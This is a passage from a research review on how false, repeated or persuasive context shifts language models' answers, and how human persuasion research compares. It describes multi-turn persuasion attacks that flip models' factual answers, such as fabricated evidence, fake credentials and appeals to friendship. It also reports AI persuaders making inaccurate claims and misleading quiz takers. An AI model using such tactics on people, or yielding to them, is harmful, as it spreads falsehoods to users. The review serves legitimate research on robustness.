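The early layers may still play a part in the choice. The logit lens detects a preference only once it takes the form that the final decoding step uses. Earlier layers could already have determined which answer the model gives, but encoded that result in a form the lens misses.

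### Predictions for copies, detail and filler

Since a head's attention weights sum to 1, each added copy of a claim should have less effect than the one before. Suppose a copying head gives 60% of its attention to the single "London" in the prompt and 40% to everything else. If each new copy attracts as much attention as the first, relative to the other text, two copies together receive 75%, four receive 86% and eight receive 92%. This agrees with the pattern in Pythia, where the second copy had a large effect and later ones had little.

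In GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, paraphrases had slightly more effect than repeated sentences. If exact copying were the only mechanism, repeated sentences should have had more effect, because they match the earlier words more closely. These models must therefore respond to the meaning of the restatements as well as to matching words.

Irrelevant prose should draw attention away from both "London" and "Poland", weakening both copying and recall, so almost any result would fit this explanation. Sentences about other capitals are a better test because they resemble the false claim and should compete with it for the copying heads' attention. As expected, adding them made the false answer less common in most Pythia models.

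Elaboration could help a false answer through both copying and recall. Each mention of London gives the copying heads another word to copy. Details such as the Thames could also raise London's score through recall, because the model already associates the two. If so, details linked to London should work better than equally long details about an unnamed city, even when both passages name London equally often. Apparently nobody has tested this.

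The tests of copies and paraphrases measured only the models' answers. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to prompts with filler and with a denial of the claim, but they didn't trace the effects to particular attention heads. The attention-based explanation of the behaviour is therefore plausible but not established.

### How context accumulates

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose a formula for how a model's behaviour changes as its context grows. They filled prompts with up to 128 questions, each paired with the answer a particular persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, would give. They then measured the probability that Llama-3.1-8B would answer a new question in the same way. In some runs they also steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal state.

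If $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ the strength of the steering, the log-odds of the persona's answer are

$$\log O = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $b$ is the starting log-odds, $a$ measures the effect of steering, and $\gamma$ is the effect of the first example. When $\alpha$ is 0, every example adds the same amount, as independent reports do under Bayes' theorem. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before. The persona's answer becomes the more likely one at

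$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

provided that the starting log-odds, with any steering included, are negative.

In an example with invented values, the reader starts at a probability of 1%, so $b = -4.60$. The first example has a likelihood ratio of 5, so $\gamma = 1.61$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no steering, the log-odds grow with the square root of the number of examples.

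| Examples | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1% |
| 1 | −2.99 | 5% |
| 4 | −1.38 | 20% |
| 9 | 0.23 | 56% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 86% |
| 25 | 3.45 | 97% |

Nine examples have the effect of three independent reports. The crossover comes at $N^* \approx 8.2$, so the model switches from the stored answer to the supplied one at the ninth example. Steering that adds 1.61 to the log-odds would lower the crossover to about 3.4. A model near the crossover can change its behaviour abruptly even though its log-odds are changing slowly.

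The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B, and were almost as accurate in two other models of similar size. The formula also fit Llama-3.1-70B, but that model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

Bigelow and colleagues use "belief" to mean the probability that a model assigns to a persona, but they did not test false facts. Each of their examples also answered a different question, whereas copies of a false sentence add no new information. The formula might still describe how a model responds to many restatements of one claim, with a large $\alpha$ for close copies, but someone would have to fit it to such data to find out.

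### Whether the true answer survives

JuICE shows that small models can often still retrieve a fact after false text has overridden it. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* reaches a similar result with a single steering direction. The researchers took facts that a model answered correctly in several phrasings but got wrong after a false passage. At one layer, they averaged the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, with and without the passage, and subtracted one average from the other:

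$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{question alone}} - \bar{h}_{\text{passage and question}}.$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ pushes the model towards its stored answers, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the context. On one set of altered passages, adding it raised the share of stored answers from 33.7% to 56.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma-2-9B.

The researchers then strengthened the contextual evidence given to Llama in four steps. Without steering, the share of replies that gave only the stored answer fell from 33.7% to 17.1%. Steering raised that share to 47.9% even with the strongest evidence. It recovered a net 35% of the other replies with the weakest evidence and 37% with the strongest. Stronger evidence evidently changed the model's unsteered answers much more than it changed the proportion steering could recover.

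The same direction also worked on other collections of facts, though unevenly. In Llama, it raised the share of stored answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact.

The meaning of the direction is less certain. The researchers interpret it as a preference between sources of knowledge. But a direction computed from irrelevant passages raised the share of stored answers on ParaConflict from 15.9% to 74.0%, nearly as much as the direction computed from conflicting passages, which raised it to 86.5%. The two kinds of direction were also similar, with cosine similarities of 0.875 to 0.899, where 1 means they point the same way. Much of the effect may therefore come from making the model act as if the prompt contained no passage.

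Zhang and Lin claim more directly that the model retains the correct answer. They found that false context changed the model's internal representation in a direction nearly at right angles to the one that raises the correct answer's logit, with average cosines between −0.06 and −0.15. If the context had directly suppressed the correct answer, the cosine would have been near −1. They conclude that models only simulate adopting the false claim, though they also write that the context fundamentally reorganizes the internal representation.

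I would not treat the near-right angle as strong evidence, since almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. Llama's cosine of −0.06 is small, but it is about four times that size, and its negative sign means the change points slightly away from the correct answer. A large change at that angle can still lower the correct answer's logit substantially.

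Probes give conflicting evidence about whether a model still encodes the correct answer when it writes a wrong one. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work showing that it may, but in the paper's own dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, a truth probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows why such a reading does not prove that the truth has disappeared. A probe trained only on cases where the correct answer and the prescribed answer always coincide can't separate the two, so it may fail in a new context even though the truth is still recoverable. A probe trained on labelled examples from both contexts recovered the truth perfectly in the main test.

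The interventions are the stronger evidence because they change the model's answer. They show that the stored fact usually remains available in small open models. But the model may not be representing "Warsaw" when it writes "London", since the question still contains "Poland" and an altered network could retrieve the capital from scratch.

### Detecting a conflict without resolving it

A model could also represent a disagreement between two texts without using that information well. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied contradictions within the context by training probes to distinguish prompts with conflicting evidence from matched prompts with consistent evidence. For most types of conflict, the probes scored above 0.85 in the middle-to-late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.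 Conflicts involving misinformation became detectable later in the network than conflicts over dates.

Despite this, the model favored whichever piece of evidence came first. Yang and colleagues compared its internal state after reading all the evidence with its states after reading each piece alone. Throughout the network, the combined state was closest to the state produced by the first piece. When the model summarized documents about different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured influence on its summary. With about three documents per prompt, an equal share would have been roughly 34%.

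They then steered the model towards the average of its states for the separate pieces. Accuracy on misinformation questions rose from 27.5% to 35.4%, and on questions about dates from 19.5% to 38.7%. This supports the idea that uneven use of the evidence was part of the problem. Not all models prefer earlier evidence, though. Llama2-7B favoured the later passage in experiments by Xie and colleagues.

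In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same gap in the written reasoning of newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used multiple-choice questions that all five models answered correctly without help, and added a document supporting a wrong answer. Only about a third of the replies mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, while Claude mentioned it more often in the explanation.

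Luo and colleagues found that every model was more likely to keep its stored answer when its explanation mentioned the conflict with the document. Misled models usually gave the false answer without mentioning any conflict, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the contradiction and gave the false answer anyway. The models wrote their explanations before choosing an option, so stating the conflict may have helped them keep the stored answer. However, this is an association, and a model that was already more likely to keep its stored answer might also have been more likely to mention the conflict.

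## Long contexts and long conversations

Most of the false texts discussed so far have been a few sentences or paragraphs long. Context can be much longer in two ways. A single false claim can appear in a very long text about other things, or false and one-sided messages can build up over a conversation, adding to the case for the claim.

### One conflicting passage in a very long text

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing the Unseen* that two models used their stored knowledge more as the prompt got longer, so more context does not always give the context more weight. They started from WhoQA, a set of short questions in which each name comes with several passages that give different answers. For each model, they kept 300 examples on which it gave one consistent answer without help, to make IWhoQA. They then gave the model a passage that either agreed with its stored answer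 or contradicted it, and added increasing amounts of irrelevant text. Prompts reached about 30,000 tokens for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and about 120,000 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Both models gave the passage's answer less often when it contradicted their stored answer than when it did not. This gap widened as the text got longer and reached 10 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B. When the two answers conflicted, the models gave the stored answer more often in longer texts, but still only in a small minority of cases.

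The 10-point gap doesn't necessarily mean that Llama came to trust its stored knowledge more. Suppose a model follows every passage it finds and sometimes falls back on its stored answer when it finds none. Let $r$ be the share of prompts in which it finds the passage, and $m$ the chance that it gives the stored answer otherwise. It then gives the passage's answer at these rates:

$$\text{agreeing passage: } r + (1-r)\,m, \qquad \text{conflicting passage: } r.$$

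The gap is $(1-r)\,m$. If $m$ is 0.8 and $r$ falls from 98% to 88% as the text grows, the gap rises from 1.6 to 9.6 points, even though the model is just as likely to follow a passage it has found. On this account, a long text weakens a false claim only by making it easier to miss, and it would weaken a true claim in the same way. Fu and colleagues instead describe a growing reliance on stored knowledge, but their results fit both accounts. WhoQA is also built around ambiguous names, so some of the conflicting passages may accurately describe a namesake.

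Another test omitted the relevant passage. As the irrelevant text grew, the models relied less on it and more on stored knowledge. Short irrelevant passages, by contrast, suppress stored answers, an effect that Jeripity Venkata treats as a baseline. The difference may be that models treat a few documents on a similar topic as a likely source of the answer, but not a huge amount of unrelated text.

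Making two models better at reading long texts also made them easier to mislead. Fu and colleagues applied STRING, a method that represents very long distances between tokens, which are rare in training, as shorter ones that the model handles well. Both models then did better on questions where only the context led to the right answer, but worse where the context pointed to a wrong answer and the model's stored answer was right.

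Training on long texts may have a similar effect. *Information Abundance Paradox* (2026) reports that lengthening the context window in pretraining improved models' closed-book answers up to a point and then made them worse. When the training context already contains the relevant information, training does less to store it in the model's weights. Pretraining with longer windows also made models rely more on context when answering. The trend in Fu and colleagues' two older models might therefore be weaker or absent in newer models trained on longer texts.

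### Dilution and competition

Liu explains the effect of surrounding text by how it divides an attention head's weights, which always sum to 1. If the relevant statement has an attention score of $s^*$ and the other tokens have scores $s_j$, the statement's share is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}.$$

Other text can reduce this share in two ways. In a simplified example where each statement is a single token, the relevant statement scores 10 and each unrelated token scores 0. The relevant statement then contributes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, to the total, and each unrelated token contributes 1.

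1. With 1,000 unrelated tokens, the statement keeps 22,000/23,000 of the attention, or about 96%. This small loss is dilution.
2. It takes about 22,000 unrelated tokens to halve its share.
3. A single rival statement that also scores 10 halves the share at once, and five such rivals leave it with a sixth. This is competition.

Liu compared the effects of length and conflicting statements by asking five open models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, to find a river's invented code, such as 4821, in texts of up to 32,768 tokens. When the rest of the text was neutral, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed between 96% and 100% at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. It fell to between 11% and 21% when the rest consisted of similar statements about codes, some of which gave the river a different code. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the models answered correctly at least 97% of the time when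 no statement gave a different code for the same item, and between 25% and 52% of the time when at least one did.

Liu also measured $a^*$ in the eight heads of each model that paid most attention to the relevant sentence. Across 126,473 trials, this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost, depending on the model, while the length of the text explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correct code lost almost no probability until the share fell to about 0.35, and then lost it quickly. Liu did not alter the attention, so these results show that attention predicts the errors, but not that it causes them.

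The low accuracy with rival codes isn't really a failure to read, because nothing in the text marks 4821 as the true code. Even a perfect reader who saw two codes for the river could only guess, and the 32,000-token texts contained about 50 rivals on average. The experiment is better evidence of how contradictory statements divide a model's choices than of whether the model can find a fact.

A false sentence competes for attention only with other text in the prompt, not with facts the model has stored. So if the rest of a long text is neutral, a false claim should keep most of its influence, which fits the small number of answers from stored knowledge in IWhoQA. A true statement elsewhere in the text should weaken the claim more than thousands of words of filler would. But an experiment with invented codes can't test either prediction.

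### Contradictory facts in one document

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, studied what makes a model choose one of several contradictory claims. They inserted three incompatible answers into about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. The answers were invented names, such as Dralveth and Fyrundell for the capital of a made-up country, so no model had a stored answer. Some names appeared once and others two or five times. The table shows how much repeating a name multiplied the odds that a model would choose it, compared with stating it once.

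| Model | Stated twice | Stated five times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.8 | 25.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.8 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.6 | 2.3 |

If the three names would otherwise be equally likely, multiplying one name's odds by 2.3 raises its probability from 33% to 54%, and multiplying them by 63 raises it to 97%. In most of the models, the second copy had more effect than the next three combined.

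These figures apply when the claims are together at the beginning of an unrelated text, and they changed with other layouts. The effect of order depended even more on layout. In Llama-3.1-8B, the third claim had about an eighth of the first claim's odds of being chosen when all three were together at the beginning, but about 14 times the first claim's odds when they were spaced out near the end. The sound or spelling of a name also mattered, as the same model's odds of choosing "Zequarith" were about a twelfth of its odds of choosing "Dralveth".

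The models almost never pointed out that the text contradicted itself. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) found the same in 12 models, including GPT-5.2. They put two conflicting names into collections of news articles, usually in two different languages, and asked each model 2,400 questions at each total length. GPT-5.2 never gave both names when the articles totalled 1,000 words, and gave both 13 times when they totalled 25,000. The models also tended to give the name that appeared in the language of the question.

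The prompt asked for "only the full name", which gave the models little reason to add a warning. When the researchers removed that instruction from some of the tests, the models reported more conflicts but still missed most of them. Östling and Kurfalı also cite earlier work in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them. A correct statement and a false one in a long document may therefore both influence a model's answer without the model mentioning that they disagree.

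Length had a clearer effect on whether the smaller models found either name. Yi-1.5-9B found neither in 32 of the 2,400 short prompts and in 1,316 of the long ones, so a weak model can evidently miss a false claim in a long text. GPT-5.2 found neither in only two of the long prompts, even with 25,000 words of text.

### Persuasion over several turns

In a conversation, a persuader can keep returning to the same claim with new arguments. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because…*, designed the test that much of the later work follows. They began with 1,500 questions that GPT-4 could answer, and had GPT-4 write a false statement and several persuasive messages for each. The test then runs as follows:

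1. The model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a "don't know" option. The test continues only if the answer is correct.
2. The user states the false claim, and the model replies freely.
3. The experimenters ask the original question again, but leave this exchange out of the conversation's history so that the model has no record of the check.
4. If the answer is still correct, the user tries again, for up to four turns in all. Every later turn in a conversation uses the same strategy.

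The simplest strategy repeats the claim. The other three add an argument from supposed facts and logic, an appeal to the speaker's credentials, or an appeal to emotion. For example, when the question is who was swallowed by a whale in the Bible, the logical message cites a made-up finding from marine palaeontology as evidence that it was Noah, not Jonah. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that each strategy had reversed by the fourth turn, for questions from Natural Questions with a specific false answer.

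| Model | Repetition | Emotion | Credentials | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 16.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 29.7 | 30.8 | 45.9 | 40.0 |
| ChatGPT | 43.4 | 40.6 | 48.5 | 58.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 47.7 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 79.2 | 83.3 | 85.5 | 88.3 |

Across all the question sets, logic was the most effective strategy in 15 of 20 comparisons and credentials in the other five. Each of these messages ended by restating the claim, so it included the repetition strategy plus a paragraph of support. The added text had an effect of its own, most visibly in GPT-4. But the experiment had no control with irrelevant text of the same length, so that effect could be due to the argument, the extra length, or both.

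GPT-4 was much more likely to abandon a correct answer than to adopt a specific false one. The logical strategy misled it on 50.2% of the questions when the messages said only that the correct answer was wrong, compared with 16.4% when they named a specific false answer.

In ChatGPT and GPT-4, the rates also rose with further repetition, and after four turns of the repetition strategy they were 1.4 to 2 times as high as after one. GPT-4's rate rose only from about 1.8% to 3.6%, though, and chance could account for much of that 3.6%. The test stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer, so the rate can't fall, and each extra check is another opportunity for a random error. GPT-4 got only 95.4% of the questions right in the first check, although the researchers had chosen questions it could answer. They attribute the difference to a sampling setting that adds some randomness.

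ChatGPT resisted repeated false claims better in conversation than in a single prompt. When Xu and colleagues put five or ten copies of a false claim in one prompt and told ChatGPT to learn them, it gave the false answer much more often than after ten turns of conversation. Its own replies between the user's messages may have helped it keep the right answer, but the instruction to learn the claim must explain some of the difference.

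The hidden checks also showed that ChatGPT could agree with a false claim during a conversation but still choose the right answer when asked separately. This happened in roughly a quarter to nearly half of conversations, depending on the question set. Scoring only the replies would have counted these cases as successful persuasion.

### Repetition without the conversation

Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, tested the effect of repetition alone by putting up to ten copies of a false sentence in a single prompt. They used trivia questions that each model had already answered correctly. The table gives the percentage each model still answered correctly.

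| Copies of the false sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 82.9 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 78.1 | 51.6 | 35.9 |
| 2 | 75.9 | 64.2 | 35.2 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 71.0 | 59.2 | 28.7 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 68.7 | 57.8 | 26.5 | 15.8 |

Measured in log-odds, additional copies had progressively less effect on GPT-4o. The first copy lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by about 1.9, the second by 1.3, the next three together by 0.25, and the last five together by 0.11. The second copy seems more damaging than the first when the effect is measured in points, with a loss of 16 points compared with 7.

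Some of the accuracy lost with the first copy of the false claim was not due to the claim itself. One unrelated sentence lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 95.8%, a drop nearly half as large as the one caused by one false sentence. Asking for the true answer helped, and GPT-4o then still answered 81% of the questions correctly after ten copies.

Fastowski and Kasneci call the change knowledge drift and suggest that repetition convinces the models. Their main evidence is that a model was usually less certain than normal when it gave a wrong answer after one false sentence, but became more certain as the sentence was repeated. They measured certainty by the probabilities of the words in the answer. Simply copying from the prompt would also raise those probabilities, as it may have done in the Pythia models. They themselves note that a prompt does not alter a model's stored knowledge.

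### When the answer changes

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) repeated the four-turn test with six somewhat newer models and added variations such as statistics, a politer tone or a message from a supervisor. The yes-or-no questions covered general facts, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful.

In Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest of the six models, 82.5% of the changes came at the first turn, and the average turn of change was between 1.1 and 1.4, depending on the subject. The model kept fewer than 5% of its answers in the basic version of the test, so almost none were left to change at later turns. GPT-4o-mini's averages were much higher, from 3.2 on medical questions to 5.3 on hateful posts. Every change came at turns 1 to 5, but the researchers scored an answer that never changed as turn 6, so the averages reflect both how early a model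 changes its answers and how often.

Larger models were not consistently more robust, where robustness is 100% minus the share of answers that went from right to wrong by the fourth turn. In the basic version, Qwen2.5-7B had an average robustness of 49.3%, compared with 32.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Answers to medical questions were the easiest to change overall. GPT-4o-mini's robustness was 84.0% on general facts but 42.9% on medicine.

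Huang and colleagues found that asking a model to state its confidence with each answer lowered its robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. They had expected that this might make models more resistant, as repeatedly expressing an attitude can do in people. GPT-4o-mini's robustness fell by 18.7 points on average, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell by between 44 and 67 points on the hateful posts. But the request often helped the two weakest models, and it raised Mistral 7B's robustness on general facts by 36 points in the basic version. Stated confidence usually declined over several turns before an answer changed, so it could be useful as a warning sign.

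In a separate set of tests, a system prompt telling GPT-4o-mini to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments raised its robustness from 60.1% to 95.0%, and training it to resist persuasion raised robustness to 98.6%. The tests did not measure whether the model would still accept a valid correction, because every message argued for a wrong answer.

More recent models can resist for longer, but persistent users have still changed their answers. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of facts such as 2 + 2 = 4 and the roundness of the Earth. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They appealed to friendship or argued that a model can't really know anything, without offering evidence against the facts themselves. In some of the earlier conversations, Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted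 that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user persuaded them that friends should trust each other.

Some of the newer models resisted pressure that had worked on older ones, but the tested facts were still vulnerable to some forms of pressure. The researchers adapted their approach to each reply and counted it as a success even if the model only suspended judgment. Their results therefore show that such conversations are possible, but not how often ordinary users would get the same outcome.

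### Moral and political views

The largest shift reported for a fairly recent model concerns opinions rather than facts. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on moral dilemmas and on requests that a safety-conscious assistant might refuse. Over ten rounds, each model then either debated a model from another family or received persuasive messages from it, and answered again. In a second experiment, models answered political survey questions before and after reading long texts by political and historical figures, or researching them on the web. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed.

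| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

GPT-5's 54.7% is weak evidence about whether ten rounds of argument could override its knowledge of a fact such as the capital of Poland. A moral dilemma usually has no answer that the model could have stored as a fact, and a good argument may be a sound reason to change position. The researchers also chose topics on which models from different families often disagree, so many of the initial positions may have been weakly held. In debates, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its starting position on a scale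 from 0 to 100.

The stated views of GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted early in the conversation and then levelled off. The models' actions, such as which tool they chose for a task, continued to change as the conversation went on. A test that measures only stated views could therefore miss some of the effect of a long conversation.

Geng and colleagues compared how models' views changed after reading 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of conservative or progressive text. Longer conservative text generally moved views further, whereas progressive text tended to have its effect early or not at all. Most of the models started with progressive views, which left them more room to move in a conservative direction.

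To find out what in the texts caused the changes, the researchers hid the sentences most closely related to each survey question. With conservative material, Grok 4 changed 90% of its positions on a selected set of topics after reading the full text, and still changed 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. They conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information. But the 50 most relevant sentences alone also changed 90% of its positions. Either part was enough by itself, so the texts probably contained far more one-sided material than was needed to change Grok 4's answers.

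## Human persuasion and the illusory truth effect compared with models

Researchers often describe models in terms borrowed from psychology. Zhao and colleagues, for example, explain a small model's response to padding as a length bias. People also tend to believe long, detailed or familiar claims, and models learn from text that people wrote. Even so, people and models may make the same mistake for different reasons, in which case a remedy for one may not help the other.

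### When people count arguments

The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, predicts when length should sway people. Elaboration here means a reader's own thinking about a message, not the detail a writer adds to it. Readers who are willing and able to think follow a central route and judge the arguments on their merits. Others follow a peripheral route and rely on simple cues.

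Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the quality of the arguments in a message, the expertise of its source, and whether the issue affected the audience personally. The quality of the arguments had the most influence when the issue affected the audience personally, and the source's expertise had the most influence when it did not.

The number of arguments can also be a cue. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo gave people either three or nine arguments. According to *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985), people who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more when given nine. Among people who cared about the issue, the effect of adding arguments depended on how good the arguments were. Wood and colleagues suggest that people may learn that length implies strength if the strong messages they encounter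 are usually longer and more detailed.

Like detail, length is evidence for a claim only as long as it is harder to supply for false claims than for true ones.

Other experiments suggest that the number of arguments doesn't always sway uninterested readers. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, compared messages containing two and six arguments. The longer message changed opinions more among people who expected to discuss the topic later, but not among the others. They responded to how likable the communicator was, perhaps because that was an easier cue. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) compared three arguments with nine, all of moderate quality, and found no significant overall difference.

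The theory is also hard to refute. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) explains that Petty and Cacioppo define a strong message as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts in people told to think about it. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, objected that if such a message failed to persuade careful readers, the experimenters could conclude that its arguments weren't strong. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) instead proposed a single route, in which an argument and an expert's name are both evidence, and some evidence takes more effort to use.

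Models fit the two-route account of persuasion only loosely. Written reasoning is an imperfect equivalent of careful thought, because it helped models resist wrong answers to exam questions but made Qwen-turbo more susceptible to fabricated news. Padding isn't a close match for the peripheral route either, because a person counting arguments would not count meaningless tokens.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

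People can also judge a detailed story more probable than a plainer version of it, which violates the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment in which one group of forecasters judged the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group judged the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations, and gave a higher probability. Nobody saw both versions, so the first group can't have taken theirs to mean a break without an invasion.

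The invasion gives a reason for the break, so it is closer to the explanations that Sun and colleagues added to false passages than to incidental detail. The forecasters were also judging an uncertain future event, so their error doesn't show that detail can override a fact that people know.

### Models that persuade people with information

Much of the newest evidence on human persuasion comes from experiments in which a language model tries to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

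The researchers gave each model one of eight strategies at random. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (tying an argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing on personal experience), both of which psychologists had recommended, did worse than the plain instruction.

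Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points in persuasive effect. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions. Across the eight strategies, the average correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain from the strategies alone.

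The strategies and models that produced the most claims also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Inaccuracy itself didn't seem to increase persuasion. Telling Llama 3.1-405B to use fabricated information lowered its persuasive effect by 0.7 points, which was not significant. However, that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether fabrication makes a model more persuasive.

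In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey later extended to October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues describe an experiment that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Models that invented plausible statistics shifted opinions more than standard human arguments did. But those models also tailored their arguments to each person, so the statistics may not have caused the larger shift.

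### Long messages, or many claims?

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing length. It compared models with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Forty-three of them returned for a second study after about eight hours of coaching, during which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

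In the second study, the researchers also limited some of the AI's messages to the length and speed of a human's. The table compares each persuader with the unrestricted AI in the same study.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
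| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The limits removed the AI's entire advantage over the coached debaters. They also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, so the experiment changed length, speed and content together. It didn't include long messages with few claims, which would have helped separate the effect of length from the effect of information.

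When their statistical analysis included both the number of words and the number of claims, the number of claims had the stronger association with persuasion. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims on a logarithmic scale explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. In a logarithmic relationship, each new claim adds less than the one before. The unrestricted AI's roughly 25 extra claims added 4.2 points, or about 0.17 each. This is lower than the 0.30 per claim in the 2025 study, although the models and conversations also differed.

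Whether the claims were true mattered less. The number of accurate claims alone explained 75% of the variation. People could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied.

Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why the number of claims matters. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, which is the peripheral route again. Long, instant messages may also leave people less time to think of objections.

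According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions that change without much thought should soon change back. The AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but the human persuaders' effect shrank proportionally more, from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. This doesn't support the idea that the AI's arguments worked because people thought less about them, but the comparison is imprecise because so little of either effect remained.

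### Wrong answers in a quiz

Most of those conversations were about political opinions, which have no correct answer. A quiz is closer to the experiments on stored knowledge. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, each with two possible answers. Some people worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 humans. The persuader argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers and human persuaders could both earn bonuses.

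Participants chose the answer their persuader wanted 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy was 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human, compared with 70.2% for people working alone. Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy by 15 points, a net loss of about a fifth of the answers people would otherwise have got right.

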